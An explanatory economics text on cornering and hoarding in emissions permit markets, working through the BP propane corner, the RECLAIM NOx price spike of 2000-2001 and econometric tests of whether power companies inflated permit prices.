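Liski and Montero's theory suggests a test for hoarding. They define a firm's efficient stock as just enough permits to cover its future emissions on the competitive path, after counting the permits it will receive. At time *t*, this stock is the sum of *u − q\* − a* from *t* until the market's stock runs out, where *u* is the firm's emissions before abatement, *q\** is its efficient abatement and *a* is the permits it receives. A firm that holds more than its efficient stock is a potential seller with market power, while a firm that holds less will have to buy.

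A firm might receive 10 permits a year and expect to emit 16 units this year, 14 next year, 12 the year after and 10 from then on. It would be short by 6, 4 and 2 permits, so it would have good reason to hold 12 in reserve, even though that is more than a year's allocation. If it held 30, its own needs wouldn't explain the other 18.

The test has to be applied at each date separately. Liski and Montero describe a large firm whose permits match its emissions over the whole programme but fall short in the early years and exceed them later. Once the early shortage has passed, the firm has more permits than it still needs and can withhold some. It could avoid this by swapping some of its later permits for small firms' earlier ones.

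The calculation is less certain in practice, because outsiders rarely know a firm's abatement costs or production plans, and the firm itself can't be sure of them. Liski and Montero assume that everyone knows future emissions and allocations, so their efficient stock leaves no margin for a cold winter or a broken filter. A firm that expects to need 12 permits might sensibly keep 15, or many more if it expects the regulator to tighten the cap. Liski and Montero avoided part of the problem in the American sulphur dioxide market, where they could use several years of actual emissions in place of cost estimates.

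An investigator would therefore want to look at what the firm did as well as what it held. It is suspicious if a firm keeps buying when it already has enough permits for its likely needs, refuses to sell at a price well above its own marginal abatement cost, or goes on storing permits when everyone expects the price to rise more slowly than the interest rate. None of this is conclusive. Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2014), economists advising the regulator of California's carbon market, warn in *Report of the Market Simulation Group on Competitive Supply/Demand Balance* that many purchases that look like ordinary prudence could also be part of a plan to withhold permits.

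Traders that emit nothing pose a further problem. They have no compliance needs, so the test would count every permit they own as excess, including those of a small speculator who can't affect the price. The size of the excess matters only relative to the rest of the market.

### How a corner works

Suppose a regulator has issued 100 permits that expire at the end of the year. Polluters have emitted 95 units and must surrender 95 permits. Permits have usually traded at 20. A polluter that falls short pays a fine of 100 for each missing permit and does not have to make up the shortfall later.

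A trader that emits nothing has bought 15 permits at 20 each, for 300 in all. The polluters own the other 85, so together they must buy 10 from the trader or pay the fine. Any of them would pay up to 100 for a permit. If the trader sells ten at that price, it takes in 1,000 and makes a profit of 700. Its other five permits are worthless because nobody needs them and they are about to expire.

The trader is a pivotal holder, meaning its stock exceeds the market's surplus. The surplus is 5 permits (100 issued less 95 needed), so anyone who owns more than 5 can leave the others short. The trader's 15% is enough to do this, even though it is far from a majority. If the surplus were 20, the same 15% would give the trader no power.

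Being pivotal doesn't guarantee a profit. If the trader holds *h* permits, it can sell *h* − 5 of them to polluters that have no other source. At a purchase price of 20 and a selling price of 100, its profit is

*100(h − 5) − 20h = 80h − 500*

With 6 permits the trader is pivotal but loses 20, because it paid 120 and can sell only one permit for 100. With 7 or more permits it makes money.

Traders often use "corner" and "squeeze" as synonyms. When they distinguish the two, "corner" means the dominant holding and "squeeze" means what happens to those who must buy from the holder before a deadline.

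The usual price of 20 makes sense only while people are unsure whether permits will run short. If they see a one-in-five chance of a shortage, a permit is worth a fifth of the fine. Once everyone knows that 5 permits will be left over, the price in a competitive market should fall towards zero. The trader in the example is therefore charging 100 for a permit that would otherwise be nearly worthless.

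The limit would be higher than 100 if polluters still owed the missing permits after paying the fine, as they do in the EU. They would then pay up to the fine plus the expected price of next year's permit for a permit today. With a fine of 100 and an expected price of 20, the limit would be about 120.

### What can go wrong for the holder

The example is generous to the trader. It assumes that people sell at the usual price without suspecting anything and that polluters have no alternative when the deadline comes. Small changes to these assumptions can turn the profit into a loss:

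| Change to the example | Permits others must buy from the trader | Trader's revenue | Trader's cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Sellers suspect a squeeze and charge 60 on average | 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Polluters abate 8 more units before the year ends | 2 | 200 | 300 | −100 |
| Polluters have 10 usable permits banked from last year | 0 | 0 | 300 | −300 |
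| The regulator sells extra permits at 40 | 10 | just under 400 | 300 | just under 100 |

Bargaining could reduce the revenue further. If a single polluter needed all ten permits, it could point out that they would be worthless to the trader the next day and might get them for much less than 100.

Borenstein and colleagues regard secrecy as essential. If other firms notice a trader building up a large holding, those short of permits will rush to buy, and some may buy extra permits in the hope of reselling them at a higher price during the squeeze. Either response raises the price before the trader has finished buying. The trader would also want to wait until late in the compliance period, or even until after it ends, when polluters can no longer reduce the emissions they have to cover.

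The paper describes how this might happen in California's carbon market at the end of its first compliance period, which covered emissions in 2013 and 2014. A firm would quietly buy permits near the regulator's minimum auction price. It would then move some of them into an account reserved for its own future compliance, from which it could not resell them, and sell the rest after other traders noticed that supply had fallen. Banking lowers the cost of withholding because the firm could still use the permits in the account in later years, whereas the holder in the invented example is left with worthless ones. Firms that were short of permits had no such flexibility, because at the time they could not use permits of a later vintage to cover the earlier period.

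There were about 329 million permits for that period. In the simulations, withholding 30 million made the price more likely to reach the level at which the regulator releases extra permits. The chance rose from about 4% to 13% with little cheap abatement available, and from about 2% to 7% with a medium amount. Withholding 55 million raised the chance to 41% and 19%, respectively.

The percentages show how often a firm would have had a chance to push the price up to the reserve, not how likely manipulation is. They are based on the assumptions that the firm could buy all those permits without raising the price and that it knew in advance how many permits the market would need.

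Even then, withholding permits works only if emissions fall within a fairly narrow range. Removing 30 million permits makes no difference if emissions are far below the cap, and there is little left to gain if they are so high that the price has already reached the reserve.

Several firms together could squeeze a market that none of them could squeeze alone. Suppose, as Borenstein and colleagues do, that California had 60 million more permits than it needed to keep the price low, and that two firms could each withhold 40 million. Neither could push up the price alone. But if one made it known that it had locked away 31 million, the other could push up the price by withholding 29 million more, without any agreement between them. Electricity regulators similarly test whether a market could meet demand without its largest supplier. For local markets, California's grid operator applies a stricter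 test that leaves out three suppliers at once.

A late squeeze would hurt polluters that had put off buying permits. A polluter could protect itself by buying steadily as its emissions accumulated. Borenstein and colleagues expected little effect on petrol or electricity prices, because the cost of permits for past emissions doesn't affect the cost of producing more. But they expected complaints about fairness, which might lead to political pressure on the regulator.

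### A corner in practice

In February 2004, traders at the oil company BP tried this with propane. Two years later the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, sued BP. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2006) gives an unusually detailed account, partly because BP recorded its traders' phone calls.

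A single pipeline system delivered the propane from storage in Texas to the Northeast and Midwest. Many traders were short, like the polluters in the example. They had sold propane for delivery by the end of February but did not yet own it, and propane from other storage sites would not satisfy their contracts.

BP began February with nearly half of the available propane and was losing money because the price had fallen from 74.5 cents a gallon on 9 January to about 63.6 on 4 February. According to the CFTC, its traders then decided to buy enough propane that others would have to buy from them. They bought in small lots to avoid attention. By 13 February, BP had rights to more than 3.2 million barrels, while the whole pipeline system held about 3.1 million.

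Two days later the pipeline ruptured, which left more propane in storage, and warmer weather reduced demand. BP had to keep buying, because the other traders could have bought any barrels it left on the market instead of buying from BP. On 25 February the high price attracted new sellers, and BP bought more than 600,000 barrels at 85 to 91 cents. By the next day it held more than 5.1 million barrels, compared with 4.3 million in the system.

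The squeeze raised the price. On 27 February BP was the main seller of any significant quantity, and some propane sold for as much as 94 cents. But BP's traders had expected to sell about 2 million barrels at a high price and make around $20 million. They sold about 700,000 barrels, roughly one in eight of those they held, to the traders they had cornered, and carried 4.6 million into March. On 1 March the average price was 61.75 cents. Building up the position cost BP more than it gained from the squeeze.

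A corner can be profitable, however. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found in its *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, which settled the case in October 2007, that the same trading desk had profited from a similar attempt in April 2003. The court also found that BP's employees had cornered the February 2004 market. BP neither admitted nor denied the findings. It agreed to pay $303 million to the CFTC and the Department of Justice, according to *BP settles with CFTC*, a report on the news site Risk.net.

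### Which permit markets could someone corner?

A permit market is in one respect easier to corner than the propane market, because high prices brought more propane onto the market, while only the regulator can issue more permits. But polluters know their surrender deadline long in advance, so they can prepare by abating or storing permits.

The size of the surplus matters most, because it determines how many permits a trader must hold before others run short. The EU's surplus was 1.02 billion allowances in 2025, so a trader there would have to acquire roughly that many. The threshold could be much lower in a new market, or in one where polluters have used nearly all their banked permits.

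If permits expire after a year, polluters can't build up a reserve against a squeeze, but a manipulator also loses any permits it fails to sell. Manipulation is easier when permits remain valid in later years, polluters can't borrow permits from those years, and nobody has saved very many yet. California's first compliance period came close to this. Limits on carrying permits over, such as those in South Korea and China, encourage firms to sell spare permits now but can leave polluters with a smaller reserve for the next shortage.

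A fixed deadline gives the holder its bargaining power, especially if the surrender date falls long after the end of the year. In the EU, during the nine months before the September deadline, operators cannot reduce the number of allowances they owe, although they can use banked ones.

Thin trading makes the price easier to move, but it doesn't always help a large holder. Its purchases are more likely to drive up its own costs and attract notice. BP's rivals were joking about a corner more than a week before the end of the month. The holder may also struggle to sell its remaining stock without making the price collapse. Private deals suit a manipulator better than open ones because other traders can't see how much the manipulator has bought.

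The official surplus can also make a market look safer from manipulation than it is. Some spare permits belong to firms that are saving them for later years or, under rules like California's, have put them in accounts from which they can't sell. Borenstein and colleagues point out that a strategic firm might then need to withhold far fewer permits than the overall figures suggest. If the polluters in the invented example held 20 more permits than they needed but refused to sell 17 of them, a trader could become pivotal by withholding 4.

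## What happened to RECLAIM's permit price in 2000 and 2001?

Firms traded RECLAIM's one-year permits privately, so outsiders could not easily see the price. For six years this hardly mattered, because the regulator had issued more permits than polluters needed. In 2000 the surplus ran out and the price rose about tenfold.

### How the market worked

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air regulator for the Los Angeles area, opened RECLAIM in 1994 to reduce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog. Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, count 390 initial participants, including refineries, power plants and factories. Each permit, called a RECLAIM trading credit (RTC), covered one pound of emissions, so a ton required 2,000 RTCs. Participants received their permits free and knew from the start how many they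 would get each year.

The first allocations were generous. Southern California was in a recession, and the district let firms base their allocations on a better year so that they could return to their old output. South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) gives the figures, in tons:

| | Permits for 1994 | Emissions in 1994 | Permits for 2003 |
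|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 9,401 | 5,306 | 1,744 |
| Refineries | 13,888 | 8,914 | 4,596 |
| Others | 18,139 | 11,094 | 6,055 |
| Total | 41,428 | 25,314 | 12,395 |

The district planned to lower the cap from 105 tons a day to about 27 by 2003. The cap was to fall by about 8.3% a year, which must mean 8.3% of the starting total, since nine cuts of that size produce the planned drop. Power plants faced the steepest reduction, 81%, because they would have had to cut the most under the rules that RECLAIM replaced.

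Permits came in two overlapping cycles, with Cycle 1 running from January to December and Cycle 2 from July to the following June. Each firm was randomly assigned a cycle, which set its compliance deadline, but it could use permits from either cycle if they were valid when the emissions occurred. For example, a refinery could cover its March 2000 emissions with Cycle 2 permits for 1999 or Cycle 1 permits for 2000. The district hoped the overlap would prevent the price swings that might occur if every permit expired on the same day.

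Holland and Moore (2008), in *When to Pollute, When to Abate?*, found that firms used many permits from the opposite cycle. In their model, the overlap between permits affects when firms abate, but giving firms different deadlines does not. The overlap was the only form of banking that RECLAIM allowed.

RECLAIM had no central exchange. Firms traded permits directly with each other or through brokers such as Cantor Fitzgerald. Many transfers had no recorded price because a company was moving permits between its own plants or handing them to a broker to sell.

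### Six years of cheap permits

*An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002), by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the fullest account of the early years, based on interviews with more than 20 firms, brokers, regulators and environmental groups. Permits for the current year cost an average of $26 a ton in 1994 and $451 in 1998. The district later estimated that control equipment would cost about $3,300 for each ton it removed, so a firm that expected permits to stay cheap had little reason to install any. Many power companies cancelled orders for catalytic units, which remove NOx from exhaust gas, and bought permits instead. Many small firms assumed that the power companies would cut their emissions and sell them the spare permits.

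The shortage was foreseeable. The district predicted in its annual reports that emissions would catch up with the cap in 1998 or 1999, and by May 1998 firms were investing in pollution controls at only about 20% of the planned rate. Firms needed 18 to 36 months to get equipment running after deciding to install it, so a firm that wanted to be protected from the shortage in the summer of 2000 had to decide in about 1998. EPA could find no corrective action by the district, and EPA admitted that neither it nor the state regulator had drawn attention to the problem.

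Banking would probably have prevented a shortage in 2000. The unused permits from 1994 and 1995 alone covered about 25,000 tons, more than seven times the eventual shortfall. EPA still thought that banking would have been a mistake in those years, because firms would have saved the surplus and delayed controls even longer, which might have increased pollution.

### The electricity crisis

California's competitive wholesale electricity market opened in 1998. Generators bid to supply power, and every successful bidder received the price of the highest accepted bid. Deregulation also left the region's power plants with several owners, which made it harder to shift permits from a plant with too many to one with too few.

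By May 2000 some RECLAIM firms were having trouble complying, and the district began offering them individual settlements. A firm that could not afford permits could pay a penalty, install controls quickly and give up an equal number of permits from a later year.

In June 2000 the permit price rose sharply. Demand for electricity was high, and drought in the Northwest had reduced the hydropower that generators had counted on. They ran their Los Angeles plants much harder and brought old boilers without pollution controls back into use. Power companies had received about 14% of the permits for 2000, enough for roughly 2,400 tons, but they emitted 6,788 tons. To cover the difference, they bought 60% of the permits expiring in June 2000 and 67% of those expiring in December, counting only permits that firms sold for money that year.

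On 20 October 2000 the district's governing board ordered an inquiry into the price. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported in January that several power companies had paid multimillion-dollar fines for excess pollution in the previous four months. On 17 January 2001 Governor Gray Davis proclaimed a state of emergency because of the threat of widespread and prolonged power cuts.

In compliance year 2000, RECLAIM firms emitted 20,491 tons but had permits for only 17,197, so emissions exceeded the cap by 19%. Power plants were 1,935 tons short, and the other firms were short by about 1,360 tons in total. Even so, 88% of facilities had enough permits.

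The electricity crisis explains only part of the shortage. Emissions in 1999 were about 20,900 tons, so the permits for 2000 would have fallen short even if emissions had stayed the same. Power plants emitted about 1,300 tons more in 2000 than in 1999, but other firms emitted about 1,700 tons less. The cap had been falling by more than 3,000 tons a year on average, and polluters had not cut their emissions as fast.

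The electricity crisis brought in buyers who needed permits immediately and could afford very high prices. If a power plant emitted one pound of NOx per megawatt-hour, a rise in the permit price from $2 to $20 a pound would add $18 per megawatt-hour to its costs, which it could recover if the electricity price rose as much. An aluminium manufacturer had more trouble passing on the cost. EPA found that several facilities stopped operating during the spike because they could make more money by selling their permits.

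### Prices and trades

The average price depended on the permit's vintage and on when firms traded it. In the table, the 1999-vintage figures come from South Coast AQMD and the 2000-vintage figures from Kolstad and Wolak:

| Vintage | Year of trade | Average price per pound | Equivalent per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1999 | $0.91 | $1,827 |
| 1999 | 2000 | $7.69 | $15,377 |
| 2000 | 1999 | $2.25 | $4,500 |
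| 2000 | 2000 | $21.11 | about $42,200 |
| 2000 | 2001 | $23.19 | about $46,400 |

The district gave two different averages for the price of 2000-vintage permits traded in the first ten months of 2000, over $45,000 a ton in its report and about $39,000 in the covering letter. These are roughly nine to eleven times the price a year earlier.

Yearly averages also understate the peak. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2011) reports that the price rose from about $2,000 a ton in January 2000 to over $120,000 a ton, or $60 a pound, in March 2001. The price peaked while Cycle 1 firms were settling their accounts for 2000, when it was too late to cut that year's emissions. This may have made them more desperate for permits.

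Kolstad and Wolak also found that the standard deviation of prices from one deal to the next rose substantially for 2000 and 2001 vintages, and they suspected that some power companies did not mind overpaying. But a steep price rise during the year will widen the spread by itself, and private trading makes it harder for buyers to tell whether an offer is reasonable.

The average trade in these vintages shrank from 134,000 permits in 1998 to 11,900 by 2001, while the number of trades rose. Kolstad and Wolak took this as a sign of a very thin market, in which anyone who sold a large part of their allocation would have brought the price down. But firms may have kept spending similar sums on each trade and got fewer permits as the price rose. At the 1999 price of $2.25, 134,000 permits would have cost about $300,000, and at the 2001 average of $23.19, 11,900 permits cost about $276,000.

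In the summer of 2000, one facility asked three brokers for quotes on a single purchase. All three went looking for permits, so other traders thought demand was higher than it was. Several industry representatives told EPA that this incident was partly responsible for the price rise. Some interviewees also accused brokers of hoarding permits and trading among themselves to create an appearance of demand. The brokers replied that they only brought buyers and sellers together, and EPA did not establish who was right.

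Firms also had an innocent reason to hold spare permits. The district sometimes audited emissions years late, and a firm that failed an audit had to make up the difference with current permits. Many firms therefore kept a reserve, which left fewer permits for sale when other firms were short.

### How the regulator responded

RECLAIM's rules required the district to review the programme and propose changes if the average permit price rose above $15,000 a ton, or $7.50 a pound. This trigger did not release extra permits, so it could not bring the price down by itself.

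The district's staff considered 25 options in January 2001. They thought one of these, an emergency price cap, might weaken the incentive to install controls and would be hard to enforce. They preferred to separate the large power plants from the other firms temporarily.

On 6 February, South Coast AQMD's emergency *Executive Order 01-03* (2001) allowed power plants with a capacity of at least 50 megawatts to pay $7.50 for each pound of emissions that their permits did not cover. In effect this was a price ceiling for power plants only, at about a third of the average permit price. To qualify, a plant first had to use all the permits it or its sister companies had held before 12 January, and it could not have sold any of them to outsiders. Without these conditions, a company could have sold its permits for $20 or more and covered its own emissions for $7.50. The district used the fees to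 cut pollution elsewhere, for instance by replacing ship engines and electrifying farm pumps.

The board wrote the separation into the rules on 11 May. Fowlie and colleagues count 14 power producers that left the trading market. These producers had to install the best available controls on their existing units by the end of 2004, and kept paying $15,000 a ton for emissions above their allocation. Other facilities that emitted at least 50 tons a year had to file plans showing how they would comply. Small firms gained access to a fund that would pay for emission cuts outside RECLAIM and give those firms the resulting permits.

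By 2002 the monthly average price was below $2,000 a ton. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the new rules. The district had calculated that if emissions stayed at their 1999 level, polluters would be 5,763 tons short of permits in 2001. Power plants accounted for 2,714 tons of that, so removing them from the market would have cut the expected shortage almost in half.

But high prices had also prompted firms to propose 66 control projects by January 2001. The district expected these to reduce emissions by 1,100 tons in 2001 and by 3,880 tons a year from 2002, with most of the later reduction coming from power plants. EPA's interviewees disagreed about whether the removal of the power plants from the market was the main reason prices fell. Some in industry thought the market would have corrected itself without intervention, and complained that sudden rule changes made it harder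 to plan. However, the projects already under way would not have closed the gap in 2001.

### Did RECLAIM reduce pollution?

In 2002, EPA judged RECLAIM's results disappointing. Emissions had fallen by 19% between 1994 and 2000, whereas the district had originally projected a fall of 65% under RECLAIM and 72% under the old rules. EPA blamed the shortfall mainly on inflated starting allocations. Its comparison had a weakness, because the old rules might also have achieved less than planners expected.

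Fowlie and colleagues instead matched RECLAIM facilities with similar Californian ones that remained under conventional regulation, also in areas that failed federal air standards. Emissions at the RECLAIM facilities fell by about 20% relative to the matched group. Because the state's economy and changes in technology would affect both groups, this comparison removes much of their influence. The result depends on how well the facilities match, and Los Angeles had worse air than the other areas and more time to meet the standards. They found similar results with other methods and comparison groups, and no significant difference in the effect between neighbourhoods with different populations.

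### RECLAIM after the crisis

Once prices had fallen, regulators worried that permits had become too cheap to encourage further pollution controls. At the end of 2004, permits were selling for less than $1 a pound, according to South Coast AQMD (2005). In January 2005 the board decided to cut the cap by more than 20% by 2011. The large power producers returned to the market as ordinary traders in 2007.

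The $15,000 trigger outlasted the crisis. *RECLAIM*, a set of slides by the environmental lawyer Bob Wyman with prices up to 2006, still listed it as a benchmark for re-evaluating the programme. Brokers and other investors outside the programme owned about 4% of the permits for 2001. The 2001 amendments made traders register their deals promptly. Slides by the district official Carol Coy show that traders also had to report forward contracts and contingent rights, which can give an investor a claim on permits still held in someone else's account. EPA's list of the main changes includes no limit on how many permits an investor could hold.

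RECLAIM later lost much of its official support. In March 2016 EPA rejected the part of the district's clean-air plan that relied on it (Dawid 2016, *EPA Rejects Southern California Plan to Reduce Fine Particulate Pollution*). A year later the district's board approved a plan to phase out the market and return to conventional rules (Heintz and Potash 2017, *Southern California's Once Groundbreaking Cap and Trade Program Is Now Riding Towards the Sunset*). The transition was slow, and LexBlog's *SCAQMD's Historic RECLAIM Program Sunset Faces Questions on the Horizon* (2019) found companies and residents still unsure how it would work. In March 2026 South Coast AQMD's *About RECLAIM* still described daily emissions reporting in the present tense, which suggests that the phase-out was incomplete but doesn't show how many firms were still trading.

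## Did power companies push the RECLAIM price up on purpose?

A company that has to buy permits normally wants them to be cheap. Kolstad and Wolak suspected that in 2000 some power companies wanted them to be expensive, because that gave the companies an excuse to charge more for electricity. They looked for signs of this in permit trades, power plant output and electricity bids. They thought the results strongly suggested that it had happened, but also called them "far from conclusive".

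### Why a generator might want expensive permits

In California's electricity market, the highest accepted bid set one price for all generators, usually across the whole state, or across southern California when power lines were congested. Both areas were much larger than the Los Angeles air district. If a plant inside the district made the highest accepted bid, its permit costs also raised the price paid to generators outside the district, which needed no permits.

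Plants inside the district also differed greatly in how much they polluted. Some emitted 0.1 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour (MWh) and others more than 5 pounds. At $21.11 a pound, the average price of 2000 permits that year, permits added about $106 per MWh to the cost of running a plant that emitted 5 pounds, but only about $2 for a plant that emitted 0.1.

Suppose a company owns three plants and the dirtiest one sets the electricity price. The table shows how the company's profit in one hour would change if the permit price rose from zero to $21.11 and the electricity price rose by the dirty plant's full permit cost:

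| Plant | Output | Rise in electricity price per MWh | Permit cost per MWh | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty, inside the district | 100 MWh | $105.55 | $105.55 | $0 |
| Clean, inside the district | 300 MWh | $105.55 | $2.11 | about $31,000 |
| Outside the district | 500 MWh | $105.55 | $0 | about $52,800 |

More generally, if the price-setting plant emits *e_s* pounds per megawatt-hour and another plant emits *e*, a rise of *Δp* in the permit price earns the other plant an extra

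*(e_s − e)·Δp*

on each megawatt-hour. A company with all its plants inside the district can therefore gain too, as long as some of them are cleaner than the one that sets the price.

Among the private power companies, Dynegy and Reliant had plants both inside and outside the district, while AES/Williams and Thermo Ecotek had plants only inside it. Duke and Mirant had no plants in the district, so they could profit from expensive permits without having to buy any.

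A company could follow this strategy without raising the permit price for everyone, because each private deal had its own price. It could overpay for a few permits and buy the rest as cheaply as possible. In the example, the dirty plant needs 500 permits for the hour. Overpaying for them by 25% costs about $2,600 extra and raises the plant's stated cost by about $26 per megawatt-hour. If the electricity price rises by the same amount, the dirty plant recovers the extra cost and the other two plants earn about $21,100 more.

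California capped wholesale electricity prices, but generators could bid what they liked below the cap. It was $750 per megawatt-hour until July 2000, when the state's market authorities lowered it to $500, and then to $250 in August. Montero suggests that generators may still have needed an excuse to bid high, since the industry had a long history of regulation and they may have expected a regulator to ask them later to justify their bids.

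Expensive permits could also help the companies justify high electricity prices to the public. Wholesale electricity averaged $31 per megawatt-hour from 1998 to May 2000 and $141 in the following summer and autumn, according to *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* (Puller 2007). Kolstad and Wolak point out that natural gas cost only slightly more in the summer of 2000 than in the previous two summers, so gas alone could not explain the increase.

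The strategy works only if competition in the electricity market is weak. Otherwise, a dirty plant that includes expensive permits in its bid loses sales to cleaner plants, and its owner wants permits to be as cheap as possible. In 2000, California's electricity imports fell to about half their earlier level, which left buyers with fewer alternatives to an expensive plant. As a result, the state's own gas and oil plants had to produce at least 10,000 megawatt-hours in about half of all summer hours, compared with 5,000 in the summers of 1998 and 1999.

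Permits also had to be scarce enough for the excuse to be believable. Kolstad and Wolak thought that before the 2000 shortage, nobody could have credibly claimed that permits were worth much.

### What the companies paid for permits

Kolstad and Wolak first checked whether power companies paid more than other buyers. They used all 1,792 trades with a recorded price in permits of the 1997 to 2001 vintages, excluding trades after 1 June 2001, by which time the market had effectively closed to power plants. They estimated how the price depended on the permit's vintage and the type of buyer. In a second version, they also accounted for the year of the trade.

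For the 1997 to 1999 vintages, they found no significant difference between types of buyer. For the next two vintages, they did:

| Buyer | Vintage | Price difference, ignoring the year of trade | Price difference, allowing for the year of trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power companies with plants inside and outside the district | 2000 | +27% | +21% |
| | 2001 | +30% | +25% |
| Power companies with plants only inside | 2000 | +17% | +11% |
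| | 2001 | +31% | +13% |
| California's three large utilities | 2000 | −15% | +13% |
| | 2001 | −20% | +4% |

(These percentages are approximate, because Kolstad and Wolak read them directly from differences in logarithms. Exact conversion puts the premium in the first two rows at 23–31% and 28–35%.)

Dynegy and Reliant, the companies with plants on both sides of the boundary, had the clearest motive and paid the most consistent premium, which was statistically significant in both versions. For companies with plants only inside the district, the estimates are less precise, and none is significant once the year of trade is taken into account.

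The main weakness of this test is that it controls for the year of a trade but not the month. Permit prices climbed steeply during 2000, so a company that bought most of its permits late in the year would have paid far more than one that bought them in the spring, even if both paid the going rate. Power companies had good reason to buy late, because they did not know until the summer how hard they would have to run their plants.

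Timing affected the results. When Kolstad and Wolak allowed for the year of trade, their estimate of what the utilities paid for 2000 permits changed from 15% less than other buyers to 13% more, while the estimated premium for Dynegy and Reliant shrank. That premium might shrink further, or disappear, in a comparison of trades from the same week.

### How they ran their plants

If permits were a real cost, the dirtiest plants should have run less as permits became more expensive. Kolstad and Wolak tested this on 92 gas and oil units across California. For every hour from June 1998 to December 2000, they compared each unit's actual output with its output in a simulation that Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Wolak published in 2002.

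The simulation estimates how much each unit would have produced if no supplier had tried to influence the electricity price. It adds up each unit's fuel, maintenance and permit costs and uses the cheapest units first. Because units sometimes break down, it repeats the calculation for each hour with 100 random sets of breakdowns and averages the results.

Kolstad and Wolak then looked at how the gap between actual and simulated output had changed since 1998, compared with units belonging to other owners:

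| Unit | Change by 1999, MWh per hour | Change by 2000, MWh per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the district; owner has plants inside and outside | +35 | +67 |
| Outside the district; same owners | +24 | +47 |
| Inside the district; owner has plants only inside | +19 | +56 |

Units inside the district ran much more in 2000 than in 1998, relative to both the simulation and other owners' units. This would be unexpected if the companies that owned them had treated expensive permits as an ordinary cost. Kolstad and Wolak concluded that the companies had held back cheaper units so that those with high permit costs would set the electricity price more often.

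However, Dynegy and Reliant's units outside the district, which needed no permits, showed a rise of 47 megawatt-hours over the same period, about 70% of the rise at their units inside the district. Something other than permits must therefore have caused much of this pattern. In 1998 the outside units ran 51 megawatt-hours less than other owners' units, relative to the simulation, and by 2000 they ran only 4 less. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that the companies had begun to hold back plants that had no permit costs.

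Kolstad and Wolak found that the gap was larger at units with higher permit costs, but in 2000 the effect was small. For companies with plants only inside the district, each extra dollar of permit cost per megawatt-hour was associated with about 0.06 megawatt-hours of extra output an hour. Even for a unit that emitted 5 pounds per megawatt-hour, with permits at $21.11 a pound, that is only about 6 megawatt-hours an hour.

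The effect per dollar was nearly a hundred times larger in 1999, at 5.6 megawatt-hours. Permits were much cheaper then, but even at the average 1999 price of $0.91, the effect was roughly 26 megawatt-hours of extra output an hour for the same unit. Kolstad and Wolak found a similar pattern in 1998. They thought that permit prices could not have served as an excuse before 2000, so something else must have made dirty plants run more, relative to the simulation, than cleaner ones in 1998 and 1999. The same cause may explain the pattern in 2000.

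One possible cause is grid reliability. Power lines can carry only so much electricity into a city, so the grid operator sometimes orders a local plant to run even when cheaper power is available elsewhere. The simulation leaves out these orders, so a dirty plant in Los Angeles that runs because of one will look as if its owner disregarded the cost of permits. Kolstad and Wolak note this problem and planned to correct for it by raising each unit's expected output to at least the amount the grid operator required. Montero cites a 2008 version of their paper and reports the same overall conclusion, but does not mention this correction in his summary.

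### What their bids implied about their costs

The third test avoids the question of which plants had to run by looking at bids. A generator with market power can charge more than its costs, but it loses sales as its price rises. The most profitable markup depends on how quickly those sales fall. If *P* is the electricity price, *MC* is the cost of one more megawatt-hour, and *ε* is the percentage change in the generator's sales when the price rises by 1%, then at the most profitable price

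*(P − MC)/P = −1/ε*

Rearranged, this gives the cost that a generator must have had in mind:

*MC = P(1 + 1/ε)*

For example, if the price is $100 and a 1% increase would reduce the generator's sales by 4%, *ε* is −4 and the implied cost is $75. Outsiders can calculate this without the generator's accounts, because they can work out the lost sales from the other companies' bids.

Kolstad and Wolak calculated the implied cost for the five large private generators in the summers of 1998, 1999 and 2000 from their bids in the real-time market. This market corrected last-minute imbalances between supply and demand. They checked how closely the implied cost followed the fuel and permit costs of each company's most expensive running unit. If a company counts a fuel or permit cost in full, an extra dollar of that cost should raise the implied cost by a dollar.

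The implied cost rose by an average of 96 cents for each dollar of fuel cost, which is statistically indistinguishable from a full dollar, but by only 45 cents for each dollar of permit cost. The permit figures for the three companies with units in the district were 63, 51 and 16 cents. When Kolstad and Wolak used only hours in which electricity cost more than $20, they got 48, 51 and 27 cents.

This is the strongest of the three tests because it directly compares permits with a cost that nobody disputes. Kolstad and Wolak report that the five companies' separate fuel figures were also consistent with a full dollar, but their own table contradicts this. One company's figure was 74 cents, with a standard error of 4 cents, and another's was $1.26, with a standard error of between 4 and 5 cents. Both are more than five standard errors from a dollar. If the method can be this far off on fuel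 for individual companies, its permit results for individual companies are also doubtful, though the gap between the averages is harder to dismiss.

The companies may also have had honest reasons to count less than the full price of a permit. Separately, Kolstad and Wolak had daily gas prices but only monthly average permit prices, at a time when permit prices varied widely from one deal to the next. If the average was a poor measure of what a company paid, the estimated effect of permit costs would be too low.

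A company might also have expected to settle with the air district instead of buying all the permits it needed. Power plants had no permits for more than a quarter of their emissions in compliance year 2000. If a company expected a settlement to cost less than $21 a pound, it would have had reason to include that lower cost in its bids.

The 45 cents is well above zero, so the generators seem to have treated permits partly as a real cost, even if they also used them as an excuse.

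### A real shortage and a rush to buy

RECLAIM was going to run short of permits in 2000 even before the electricity crisis made power companies run their plants harder. Under these conditions, one would expect the permit price to rise steeply even without manipulation.

Puller's study of the electricity market partly supports this view. He found that all five large generators used market power, sometimes holding back output when the price was above their cost of producing more. But prices were close to what he would expect if each company had acted alone in its own interest, and he found no evidence of tacit collusion. Competition weakened slightly in the second half of 2000. Puller attributes the surge in electricity prices mainly to higher costs and to changes in demand that gave each company more power over the price.

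A shortage explains why permits became expensive for everyone, but not why power companies would pay more than other buyers. Montero offers a possible reason. In private deals, the price depends on how badly each side needs to trade. A generator that could sell electricity at very high prices needed permits quickly, so it was in a weak bargaining position. An aluminium manufacturer could wait, look elsewhere or cut production.

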